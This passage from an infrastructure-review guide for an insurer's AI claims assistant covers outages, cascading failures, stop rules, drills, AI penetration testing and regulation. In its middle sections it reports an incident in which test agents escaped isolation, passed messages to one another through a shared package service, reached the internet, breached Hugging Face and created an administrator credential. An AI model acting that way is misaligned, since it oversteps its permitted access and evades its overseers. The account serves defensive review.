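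| A compiler bug could drop the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, with no share given | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. The post-mortem gives both dates for the third bug.

A routine change on 29 August to the way Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the first bug affect more requests. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, its coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a low misrouting rate can affect many users. At 0.8 per cent per message, someone who sends 50 messages has a one-in-three chance of at least one misrouted message, if each message is routed independently. But follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had many more misrouted messages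 than the average suggests. Customers who reached Claude through other companies were largely unaffected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, and it released changes to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the bugs:

- Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the test scores hardly moved.
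- The scores varied too much by chance to show a small decline.
- Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation.
- Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.
- When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't connect them with that day's routing change.

The third bug had also been hidden, by a workaround that engineers added for a related fault in December 2024. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause, but it had also been protecting users from a deeper bug that nobody knew about. A reviewer should ask what each old workaround still does before anyone deletes it.

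Fingerprints of the weights wouldn't have revealed any of these bugs, because none of them changed the model. The insurer's canary check would have done little better. At a misrouting rate of 0.8 per cent, a sample of 2,600 answers would include about 21 misrouted ones. If one in ten of those were harmful, the whole sample would contain 4.7 harmful answers on average, and the alarm, set at six, would sound only about a third of the time. In practice the check would not have run at all, because a routing change is not a model release.

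It would be more useful to send a fixed set of questions through every route and server each hour and compare the answers. Anthropic plans something similar, with more sensitive tests that run continuously on the live systems. The insurer should also put routing changes on the release list, so that it can match a sudden rise in complaints with recent changes.

Complaints were the first sign of trouble at Anthropic, but they are a poor guide to the cause. IBTimes Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?* describes a fault at OpenAI on 1 December 2026 that affected only customers' usage reports. More than 80 per cent of the problems people reported to the tracking site Downdetector at the time concerned ChatGPT, which the fault did not affect. If the insurer's website automatically attached the server, route and version to each complaint, staff would have to guess less.

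### How one overload causes another

In a cascading failure, one part fails and the extra load makes others fail too. Suppose each of the insurer's two servers can work on 20 questions at a time and spends ten seconds on each, so it can answer 120 a minute. At the busiest time, 160 questions arrive each minute, 80 for each server. If one server stops, the other receives all 160 and can't keep up.

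Retries make this worse. If the website automatically tries each failed question up to three more times, the number of attempts per minute is

attempts = 160 × (1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³), where *f* = 1 − 120 ÷ attempts

Here *f* is the share of attempts that fail, and solving the equation gives about 410 attempts a minute for the same 160 questions. At best, the server still answers 120 questions a minute. More likely, it spends time on questions whose askers have given up, answers fewer than 120 and eventually crashes. When the first server comes back, it must handle the whole load alone. Allowing only one retry per question would reduce the attempts to 240 a minute, and the gateway could help further by refusing questions beyond the server's capacity.

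A slow dependency can have the same effect while both servers are working. Suppose half the questions need the claims database, which has stopped responding, and the tool waits 30 seconds before it gives up. The average question now takes 25 seconds instead of ten. The number of questions in progress on each server is the number arriving per second multiplied by the seconds each one takes:

normally: 80 ÷ 60 × 10 = 13

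with the slow database: 80 ÷ 60 × 25 = 33

The server has room for 20, so customers with general questions have to wait as well.

A circuit breaker is software that cuts off calls to a failing dependency. For example, after five failed calls in a row, it might block all calls to the database for a minute and then let one through as a test. If that call works, normal service resumes. If not, the breaker waits another minute. In the meantime, users who ask about claims get an immediate apology, and the servers have capacity for other users' requests.

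The reviewer should find out what the assistant does while the breaker is refusing calls. A language model that gets no answer from a tool may invent a claim status, so the customer should receive a fixed message written by staff. The reviewer should also ask what happens when a call times out, because the database may have closed a claim even though its reply never arrived, and a retry could repeat the change. If each change has its own number, the database can detect the repeat. A breaker on the output filter has to fail closed, like the filter itself.

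Reduced service means keeping part of the service running on purpose when the rest can't run safely. The insurer could plan four levels:

| Level | What customers get | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Full service | Answers and changes to claims | Everything |
| Read only | Answers about their own claims | Website, servers, filter, claims database |
| General questions | Answers about how claims work | Website, servers, filter |
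| Written replies | Fixed text and a telephone number | Website |

Each level should depend on fewer components than the one above it. If the filter depends on the database, the third level would fail along with the second. The last level also sends users to a call centre, and one staffed for ten calls a minute can't handle 160, so the fixed text should answer the most common questions before it gives the phone number.

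### A monitoring change that disabled what it watched

On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed software to collect more detailed measurements of its own systems, and the installation disrupted all its services for more than four hours (OpenAI, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, 2024).

OpenAI runs its models on clusters, groups of machines managed by software called Kubernetes. One part of Kubernetes, the control plane, administers the cluster, while other machines answer users. The new monitoring software made every machine send requests to the control plane, and the work needed to handle each request grew with the size of the cluster, so the total load grew roughly with the square of that size. A live cluster 100 times as large as the test cluster would therefore have had about 10,000 times the load, which helps explain why the test cluster showed no problem. Engineers had checked how much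 memory and processing the new software would use, but not how it would affect the control plane.

The machines that answered users were designed to keep working if the control plane failed. But they relied on it for the addresses they used to find each other, a dependency that is easy to overlook. Each machine kept a copy of these addresses. The copies expired over about 20 minutes, so services seemed healthy while the change spread to more clusters. Once the copies had expired, the many new lookups put even more load on the control plane.

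Alerts fired at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers identified the cause at 3:16, just as customers began to notice. Recovery took until 7:38. The engineers needed the control plane to remove the monitoring software, but it was too overloaded for them to access. They shrank clusters, blocked new requests and added capacity until they could access it. Some clusters then recovered slowly because many services tried to download what they needed at the same time.

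OpenAI promised to release infrastructure changes in stages, monitor the control plane as well as the services, build emergency access for engineers, and reduce dependence on the control plane. Cloudflare's engineers had similar trouble reaching their tools a year later.

People tend to review monitoring lightly because it only reads data. The insurer should treat a change to its monitoring software like any other release and deploy it to one server first. It should also make sure the rollback job and the alerts still work when the servers are overloaded, for example by running them on a separate machine with its own login.

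### Suppliers that share a supplier

Login systems link products that otherwise have little in common. On 13 November 2026, a login fault kept some users out of both the Claude chatbot and Claude Code, according to NewsBricks' *Claude AI Outage* (2026). A separate fault at Microsoft affected Claude's connections to Microsoft 365 the same day. Customers could easily have mistaken the two faults for one and waited for the wrong company to fix their problem.

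A second supplier may not be a reliable backup either. UNN's *ChatGPT has experienced a major outage* (2026) links to a report that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had major outages at the same time on 3 September 2026. UNN gives no cause, and it may have been a coincidence, but suppliers often rent from the same few cloud and network companies. The insurer runs its own model, so it should check whether its website host, its cloud provider and the service that sends alerts to the engineer's phone depend on the same company. If one network company serves all three, its failure would stop both the assistant and the alerts about the outage.

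### A permitted link between isolated workloads

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task by using software tools. The tests measured how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, so OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards in its public products.

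According to OpenAI's technical report, each test ran in its own isolated environment. Many tests needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared package service through a shared credential. The agents used the service to leave messages for each other, at first without having to break into it, and later exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Two protections that had looked separate, keeping tests apart and keeping them off the internet, both depended on a service that the design allowed every test to use.

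| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the messages, and some agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the evaluation, and they decide that it does not need to stop |
| 5 and 6 July | After the service fails, OpenAI repairs it, removes the shared credential from new workloads and keeps the service in place |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume |
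| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through the repaired service |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in and blocks access to the package service, which it later removes |

This account is OpenAI's own. OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike to validate the main findings, and asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, for an independent review. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI asked the two to cover only 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says their agreement limited them to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It did not cover how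 well the safeguards worked, the extent of the compromise or the planned repairs. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

The outside review covers a period that begins after the decision of 27 June and the repairs of 5 and 6 July, so it does not confirm OpenAI's description of either. Those are probably the two most important events for a review of infrastructure.

### Repairing a fault and removing a dependence

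The July repairs closed the route that responders had found, and removing the shared credential was a real improvement. But the workloads still relied on the package service for isolation, so any other flaw in that service could undo it. The agents found such a flaw within about two days of the repairs.

In an attack graph, repairing a flaw makes an arrow harder to follow, while removing a dependence deletes the arrow. A reviewer can tell which has happened by asking what an intruder could reach with full control of the repaired service. If the answer is the same as before the repair, the dependence is still there. The difference grows with time. If someone finds a new flaw in such a service in one month out of ten, the chance of at least one in a year is

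1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72

and repairing each flaw quickly does not lower that figure.

Repairing first makes sense because a repair may take hours, while building another way to supply the packages the workloads need could take weeks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance, even though another team had seen some of this activity in May. It is harder to justify restarting the riskiest tests before anyone had decided whether to keep the shared service. After any compromise of a shared service, the insurer could require that decision in writing and keep the affected work paused until someone has made it.

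The insurer may have created a similar service by following good advice to keep its own copies of libraries. Those copies protect it from altered packages, but a store that every machine uses also connects those machines. The live servers don't need the store, because their libraries are included in the base image. Build machines only need to read from it, and a single import job can do all the writing. Staging should have a separate copy with separate credentials, because the maintenance account came from there.

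Revoking a stolen credential doesn't help much if the intruder also has the signing key used to make new ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July another OpenAI model created a new administrator credential using key material left behind by earlier agents. Agents also read 956 stored secrets that day, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The insurer should keep its monitoring credentials out of the store that the servers use. After a break-in, it should replace the signing keys as well as the passwords.

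### Who can stop the service, and when

The alert of 27 June worked, and the staff on duty correctly traced it to an evaluation. They then advised against stopping the evaluation. More monitoring would not have changed that decision, although a rule about what to do when unsure might have.

OpenAI has since introduced such a rule. When a severe alert calls in the safety, security and research teams, they have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. The teams now have to justify continuing rather than stopping. OpenAI is also building tools to halt a whole type of evaluation at once and to end a run if nobody responds. It plans to specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

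How disruptive the rule is depends on how many alerts are false, and OpenAI gives no figures for that. Staff who pause important work every week because of false alerts will be under pressure to find reasons to continue. A mistaken stop disrupts less work if it is only partial. The insurer could let the engineer on duty switch the assistant to read-only at any time without permission, but require the release manager and a claims handler to agree before full service returns. If nobody answers a severe alert within 15 minutes, the tool could lose its permission to change claims automatically.

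The reviewer should test the arrangement on paper with an awkward case, such as a Saturday night when the alerts show twice the usual number of closed claims but every answer the engineer reads looks normal. If the written rule doesn't say what to do, the engineer will probably wait until Monday.

### Independent layers of isolation

OpenAI now uses several layers of isolation for its riskier workloads. Each workload runs inside a virtual machine, which separates it from the host computer. Two sets of network controls, one around the workload and one around the whole cluster, restrict what it can reach. Workloads should not be able to change these limits, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that workloads share. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on isolation alone for highly capable models, and describes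 monitoring of all internal uses in which a model has tools.

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on 1 October without live internet access, and that OpenAI's own red-teaming agents still found ways past some of the isolation. OpenAI says it has dealt with these. The findings suggest that the extra layers are needed, since a layer that looked sound as designed had gaps.

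Layers help only to the extent that they fail independently, so the reviewer should ask for a list of the people and accounts that can change each layer and look for names that appear on more than one list.

The evidence that the new monitoring would have prevented the July break-in is encouraging but weak. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying the recorded activity. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, which made it easier for them to detect than a new one would be. A real case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes,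 and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Outsiders will soon be able to check some of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of this kind, and Apollo will ask whether the existing safeguards would detect a model secretly working against its developers. The article does not mention an assessment of the isolation layers or of who can order a stop. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may reveal more about those decisions, though so far it only alleges a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including this one.

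## Testing the control points, reporting and repeating the review

So far, the insurer's team has worked mostly from diagrams, settings and logs. It expects the canary check to stop a bad model and the rollback to restore version 8, but nobody has seen either work under pressure. The team now has to trigger failures on purpose without causing the losses it wants to prevent.

### Five tests in order of risk

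It makes sense to start with the safest test, because each test can reveal faults that would make the next one dangerous or pointless. For example, there is no reason to schedule a live rollback to version 8 if the settings show that somebody has deleted its prompt.

| Test | What happens | Safeguards | Stop if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Staff talk through an imagined failure | Nobody touches a live system | A real alert arrives | A timeline of who would do what, and every question nobody could answer |
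| Configuration check | A reviewer compares live settings with approved ones | A read-only account that cannot see passwords | The check would have to change something, or it displays customer records | A dated copy of the settings and a list of differences |
| Fault injection in staging | Engineers break one part of the test copy and watch the rest | Invented customers, and credentials that do not work on the live system | Anything in staging contacts a live system | Logs of the fault and of each control's response |
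| Rollback drill | Engineers return the live service to the earlier release | A quiet hour, one server at a time, and a tested way back | Errors exceed 2 per cent, or a server reports an unapproved fingerprint | Times for each step, and fingerprints from both servers |
| Authorised adversarial test | Testers try to defeat a control as an attacker would | Written permission, a list of permitted systems, and someone watching throughout | Testers reach another system or real customer data, or the service slows down | A record of every action, and of what the staff noticed |

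The leader of a tabletop exercise should release information in the order staff would get it in a real incident. Suppose version 9 is giving wrong answers, the release manager is on a plane and the supplier's phone goes to voicemail. The engineer on duty should open the real contact list and name the account that can start a rollback. People tend to describe the steps in the written procedure, so the exercise can show that a plan has gaps but not that a complete plan will work.

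Engineers can use fault injection to recreate the false pass that version 8 got from its canary check. They can slow staging's network until the new version fails to load in time, then confirm that the check blocks the release. After testing single faults, they should break components that several controls share, such as the login system that both monitoring and the rollback job use.

The insurer can't put a harmful model into service for the rollback drill, so engineers can confirm that version 8 has no known security flaw, then pretend that version 9 is faulty and send a test alert. The clock should start when the imagined fault begins, because the loss the insurer wants to prevent is a wrong version serving users for over an hour. If the alert and the engineer's decision take 45 minutes, a 20-minute rollback still fails because the total is 65 minutes.

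An adversarial test needs the strictest rules. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, describe a good example, in which people and AI agents attacked a university's live network. The researchers ruled out anything that might interrupt a service, destroy data, lock people out of their accounts or trick staff. A researcher watched each agent continuously while someone from the university's IT department watched the network. The researchers could stop an agent by ending its program, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection, so they had a fallback if one method failed. They saw no activity that was unsafe or outside the permitted systems.

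The IT staff knew about that test and approved some actions they would normally have blocked, so the test couldn't show whether they would have noticed a real intruder. The insurer could tell only the head of security and one deputy, and leave the engineer on duty to respond as usual. The head of security or the deputy would have to be reachable throughout, to stop the engineer from shutting down the service or calling the police.

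### How much twenty successful drills prove

Suppose the insurer runs 20 rollback drills and all of them succeed. If the true chance of failure is *p*, the chance of that result is

(1 − *p*)²⁰

With the 5 per cent failure rate in the fault tree, this is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, so a clean record would be unsurprising. With a failure rate of 14 per cent it is about 0.05. At 95 per cent confidence, then, 20 successes rule out only failure rates above about 14 per cent. The same calculation for other numbers of drills gives:

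| Drills, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The insurer needs 59 successful drills in a row to support the assumed 5 per cent, because 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.049. If it decided beforehand to allow one failure, it would need 93 drills. But a failure should usually lead to a repair, and drills of the old design are weaker evidence about the repaired one.

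If rollback really failed 14 per cent of the time, the chance of a loss per release would be about 0.000086 instead of 0.000038, even without the maintenance account.

The calculation assumes that the drills are independent and that conditions resemble those of a real emergency. Twenty drills on one quiet afternoon, with the same engineer and the same two versions, are closer to one drill repeated 20 times than to 20 independent drills. The effect can be roughly estimated with the formula for AI judges that share errors. If the results of 59 drills had an average correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about nine independent drills, and a failure rate as high as 28 per cent would remain plausible.

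At one drill a week, 59 drills take more than a year, and by then engineers will probably have changed the rollback job. The insurer could test the mechanical part every night in staging, which would reach 59 tests in about two months, and run a few live drills a year at awkward hours. It should report the two sets separately, because nightly tests of a script that restores files provide no evidence that a tired engineer will start it. Even a few drills are worthwhile, because a rollback that fails half the time has a 97 per cent chance of failing at least once in five drills.

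No similar calculation works for adversarial tests, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. Lin and colleagues' results show how much one tester can miss. Their ten professionals found 49 different flaws between them, but none found more than 13, and most flaws appeared in only one or two people's reports. Nobody could have covered the whole network, since it had about 8,000 machines and each person had roughly ten hours. But a company that hires one tester for a few days and gets a clean report is in much the same position.

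### Properties that must always hold

Some controls can tolerate a certain number of failures. The canary check allows up to five harmful answers before it stops a release. A security invariant is a property that must hold all the time, so a single exception is a fault. The insurer might choose these:

| Invariant | Test after a change |
|---|---|
| Only the model team and the release manager can write to the live registry | Compare the live permissions with the approved list, then try to write with another account |
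| No single identity can alter both a release and the alerts about it | Trace everything each identity can reach, including through scripts and groups |
| Servers load only complete, approved releases | Offer a staging server a release with one altered file |
| Customers can open only their own claims | Log in as one invented customer and request another's claim |
| The engineer on duty can always make the assistant read-only | Use the control while the staging servers are overloaded |

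Most of these tests involve trying something the system should refuse. This gives better evidence than reading a setting does, because a rule can look correct and have no effect. The second invariant needs checking per person as well as per account, because if one engineer holds two accounts, someone who steals that engineer's laptop may get both.

Software can run the quick tests after every change to code, permissions, prompts or network settings, and stop the release if one fails. It should also run them every day, because the changes that cause trouble often go unrecorded. The slower tests can run overnight.

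A checking program that loses permission to read the registry's settings may find no violations and report that everything is fine. Like the canary check, it should fail closed. Once a week, somebody should add an unapproved identity in staging to confirm that the program detects it. People who can change the registry shouldn't also be able to change the program that checks it.

Fixed tests find only the routes someone thought to test. Before the July 2026 break-in, a connection test might have found no route from OpenAI's test environment to the internet, because nobody yet knew of the flaw that the agents used. Testing such an invariant properly also requires a person or system that keeps looking for new routes.

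### Continuous testing by AI agents

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes planned tools that will use the company's own models to regularly test the security of its research environments. The tools are meant to find weaknesses in software components, supporting services and infrastructure settings, and in combinations of them. The first assessments use OpenAI's existing red-team processes, and the company wants to move towards agents that work continuously and with more autonomy. It also plans automated probes that check whether controls still work, and decoys that raise an alert when an intruder touches them.

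The aim is to check "critical security invariants" more often, but the testing plan doesn't list them. One can infer an example from the network rules elsewhere in the report, which bar high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system.

OpenAI lists this work under "Changes made", but much of the text describes tools still in development. OpenAI's red-teaming agents had tested the new isolation by October, so at least part of the plan was in use by then. The report gives no figures for how many flaws the agents find, how many they miss or how many of their findings are wrong.

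Lin and colleagues provide some of those figures for an earlier generation of models. They compared ten paid professionals with six existing AI agents and with ARTEMIS, their system for directing several agents at once. All of them worked on the same university network with an ordinary student's access. The researchers ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours, once with GPT-5 and once with a mixture of models, but counted only the first ten hours for the comparison with the professionals.

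The counts below follow from the totals and percentages in the study:

| Testers | Reports | Valid | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals | 71 | 69 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS with mixed models | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Three runs of other agents | 19 | 12 | 7 |

The remaining three agents found nothing. Two refused the task and one got stuck early on.

ARTEMIS with mixed models came second overall on the researchers' score, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The score gives extra credit for technically difficult flaws, which is unusual in penetration testing. The same run would have come third by number of valid findings.

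The study's cost comparison should also be read carefully. It contrasts $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 an hour for a professional. The $18 version used GPT-5, and almost half of its reports were false. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the professional.

Someone has to check every false report. If an agent produced 11 reports a week, five of them false, and each took two hours to investigate, the insurer would spend ten hours a week on problems that don't exist. In one case, an agent reported a successful login when the website had sent it back to the login page, a mistake that a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

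The agents and the professionals missed different things, which is a good reason to use both. The agents struggled with programs that need a mouse and a screen, and overlooked a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. But both ARTEMIS runs found a flaw on an old server that the professionals had abandoned because their browsers couldn't open its page.

When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. They conclude that it was worse at recognising where to look than at carrying out the test. A review that has already identified the critical control points could supply such hints. The evidence is thin, because the researchers made one attempt at each level of hint detail and more detailed hints didn't always help.

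The sample was too small for reliable statistical comparisons, and a typical penetration test lasts one or two weeks. The models date from 2025, so today's agents may do considerably better. The study also tested a university network, so it is weak evidence of how well an agent would judge a release pipeline or a rule about who can stop the service.

A testing agent would be another powerful identity on the insurer's map. It should have its own credential, a fixed list of systems and a stop control on a separate machine. OpenAI's plan covers repairs as well as tests, and a program that can change settings needs more access than one that only looks for flaws. The insurer's agent could suggest repairs, which would then go through the ordinary release process. The insurer should also avoid relying on one model both to look for weaknesses and to judge whether the monitoring would catch them,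 because the model could have the same blind spot in both jobs.

### One complete finding

A finding should contain enough detail for somebody outside the team to decide what to do and check later that it worked. The maintenance account might appear in the report like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | A wrong model version serves users for over an hour |
| Path | A person with the account's credential could add an altered model with a false approval, loosen the canary limit and mute the alerts. Engineers and contractors can edit scripts that use the account |
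| Affected control points | Approval, canary check and alert |
| Evidence | The live settings show all three permissions. In staging, the account added a harmless test file, changed the limit and muted a test alert |
| Uncertainty | The team found no sign of misuse, but the logs cover only 90 days. The chance of misuse per release is a guess, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The total chance of a loss is then between 0.00014 and 0.001 |
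| Owner | Head of security, who can hold back the first release |
| Repair | Remove all three permissions from the live system, replace the credential and give staging a separate account |
| Retest | A reviewer who did not make the repair tries all three actions with the old and new credentials. Every attempt must fail. A normal release and the nightly clean-up in staging must still work |

The evidence and the uncertainty are in separate rows so that a manager who doubts the guess still has to deal with the permissions.

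Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to verify that a repair hasn't introduced a new problem. This is the last part of the retest, and it is easy to leave out. If removing the permissions stopped the nightly clean-up, staging would slowly fill with old models, and a busy engineer might fix that by restoring the permissions. The team should add the repaired permission to the daily invariant checks and close the finding only after the retest succeeds.

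If the owner accepts a risk instead of fixing it, the report should record the owner's name, the reason and the date the acceptance expires. Without an expiry date, a decision made for the first month of a small trial may still apply when every customer uses the assistant.

The insurer will probably need two versions of the report. The full version goes to the people who make the repairs. Directors need to know the loss, the uncertainty, the owner and the deadline, but few of them need a description of the path.

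### When to reopen the review

The team has already decided that new suppliers, tools, permissions and model abilities are reasons to revisit the questions about critical control points. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), written for developers of general-purpose AI models, lists similar reasons to update a safety report, including further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, and new uses. It also lists serious incidents and near misses, including those involving a similar model, and evidence that earlier tests were less reliable than the developer thought.

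The code is about the risks of models, but its list suggests some further triggers for the insurer:

- **A near miss:** If an alert reaches the engineer after 50 minutes, the rollback may still meet the one-hour limit, but the team should retest the alert and the hours of duty.
- **An incident at another company:** The team should look for the same dependence in its own map. It doesn't need to repeat the whole review.
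- **A broken invariant:** The team should find out how the exception arose, when it began and which releases it could have affected.
- **A change of people:** If the only engineer who has performed a rollback leaves, the insurer needs a new drill even though the software is the same.
- **A better test:** If a new tool finds a serious flaw that earlier tests missed, older clean results from those tests deserve less trust.

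Under the code, developers who deliberately change a model should finish the new assessment before they release the change. The insurer could apply the same rule to new tools and permissions. It should also repeat the review on a fixed schedule, because 20 small changes can alter a system as much as one large one without any of them triggering a review. Under the code, developers should also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and that interval seems reasonable for the insurer too.

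### Is this security theatre?

A company could run all these exercises, announce that it has "red-teamed" its infrastructure and change nothing. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre, meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They examined six published exercises and found no common standard for disclosure. Only three had released examples of the risky behaviour testers found. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

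Their criticism is narrower than their paper's title suggests. They accept that red-teaming can be valuable and that companies may use it effectively in private. Their examples were also tests of models from the field's early years. But the problem could easily be worse for infrastructure, because outsiders can try a chatbot themselves but can't inspect its release pipeline.

Feffer and colleagues propose questions for every exercise, including what resources it used, who may read the results, why any details are secret and who is responsible for repairs. For a review of infrastructure, a company could answer the charge by disclosing:

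- what the team examined, what it left out and who chose the limits
- who the reviewers were, what access they had and how many hours they spent
- how many serious findings the company repaired and retested, and how many it accepted
- at least one decision that the review changed, such as a removed permission or a delayed launch
- what the company kept secret, why, and which outsiders have seen it

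None of this requires publishing how to break into the system. The outside reviewers of the July 2026 incident published the limits of their work, which helps readers judge how far the conclusions apply.

Changed decisions are probably the most convincing evidence, because the company has to give something up to make them. The number of findings is much weaker evidence. A team can increase it by reporting trivial faults, and a low number could mean either a good system or a careless review.

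Follow-up matters as much as disclosure. An independent reviewer could repeat the retests for a random sample of closed findings. If ten repairs from a long list all passed, about a quarter of the repairs on the list could still plausibly have failed, so the sample needs to be larger than that. After a year, the company should also compare its incidents with the review. If a rollback that the team called sound fails in an emergency, the company should report that too.

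A company that does all this could still conduct a poor review, but outsiders would have some way to find out. If it publishes only that a review took place, the criticism still applies.

### What the law requires

The European code and a new Illinois law both involve outside reviewers, but neither expressly requires outsiders to test deployment infrastructure in every case.

| Provision | Status | Outside review |
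|---|---|---|
| EU code, model evaluations | Voluntary | Expected, with two exceptions |
| EU code, security of models and infrastructure | Voluntary | Expected if the developer's own expertise is inadequate |
| Illinois audit | Binding from 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance, with no express duty to test infrastructure |

CSET describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The code bases its security commitment on Article 55(1) of the Act. A developer of the most capable general-purpose models can decline to sign the code but still has to comply with the Act.

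Developers who sign the code commit to protecting their models and physical infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. The code's measures include regular outside security reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate" and frequent red-teaming "as appropriate", though it does not require outsiders to do the red-teaming. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it explains why. The developer includes any outside security report in its report to the Commission's AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows.

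The code's commitment to independent testing is considerably firmer for the model itself than for the systems that deliver it. The code expects independent evaluators for the model unless it is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed, or the developer has searched and failed to find anyone qualified. The security commitment is mainly about keeping models from being stolen or misused by intruders, so a slow rollback would largely fall outside it.

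The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, goes further by requiring companies to hire an independent auditor every year. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result.

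The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the part of the law that requires it to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company secures unreleased model weights, responds to serious incidents and manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls. The law gives the auditor access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, although the company may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it.

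This could include a close look at infrastructure, but much depends on what the company puts in its framework. The auditor can ask for records of quarterly rollback drills if the company promises them there, but may have nothing specific to check if the framework doesn't mention rollback. The law also defines catastrophic risk as the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of incident. Most failures of the claims assistant would cause far less harm than that.

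Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) calls the Illinois requirement unique in American AI law, but notes that a draft federal bill would have the government license independent reviewers and that Virginia is studying a similar scheme.

The insurer is too small to be covered by the Illinois law and didn't train the original model, so these rules mainly concern its supplier. It may have other duties under insurance or data-protection law. It can use its contract to require the supplier to share the results of any outside security review of the model and to take part in a rollback drill.
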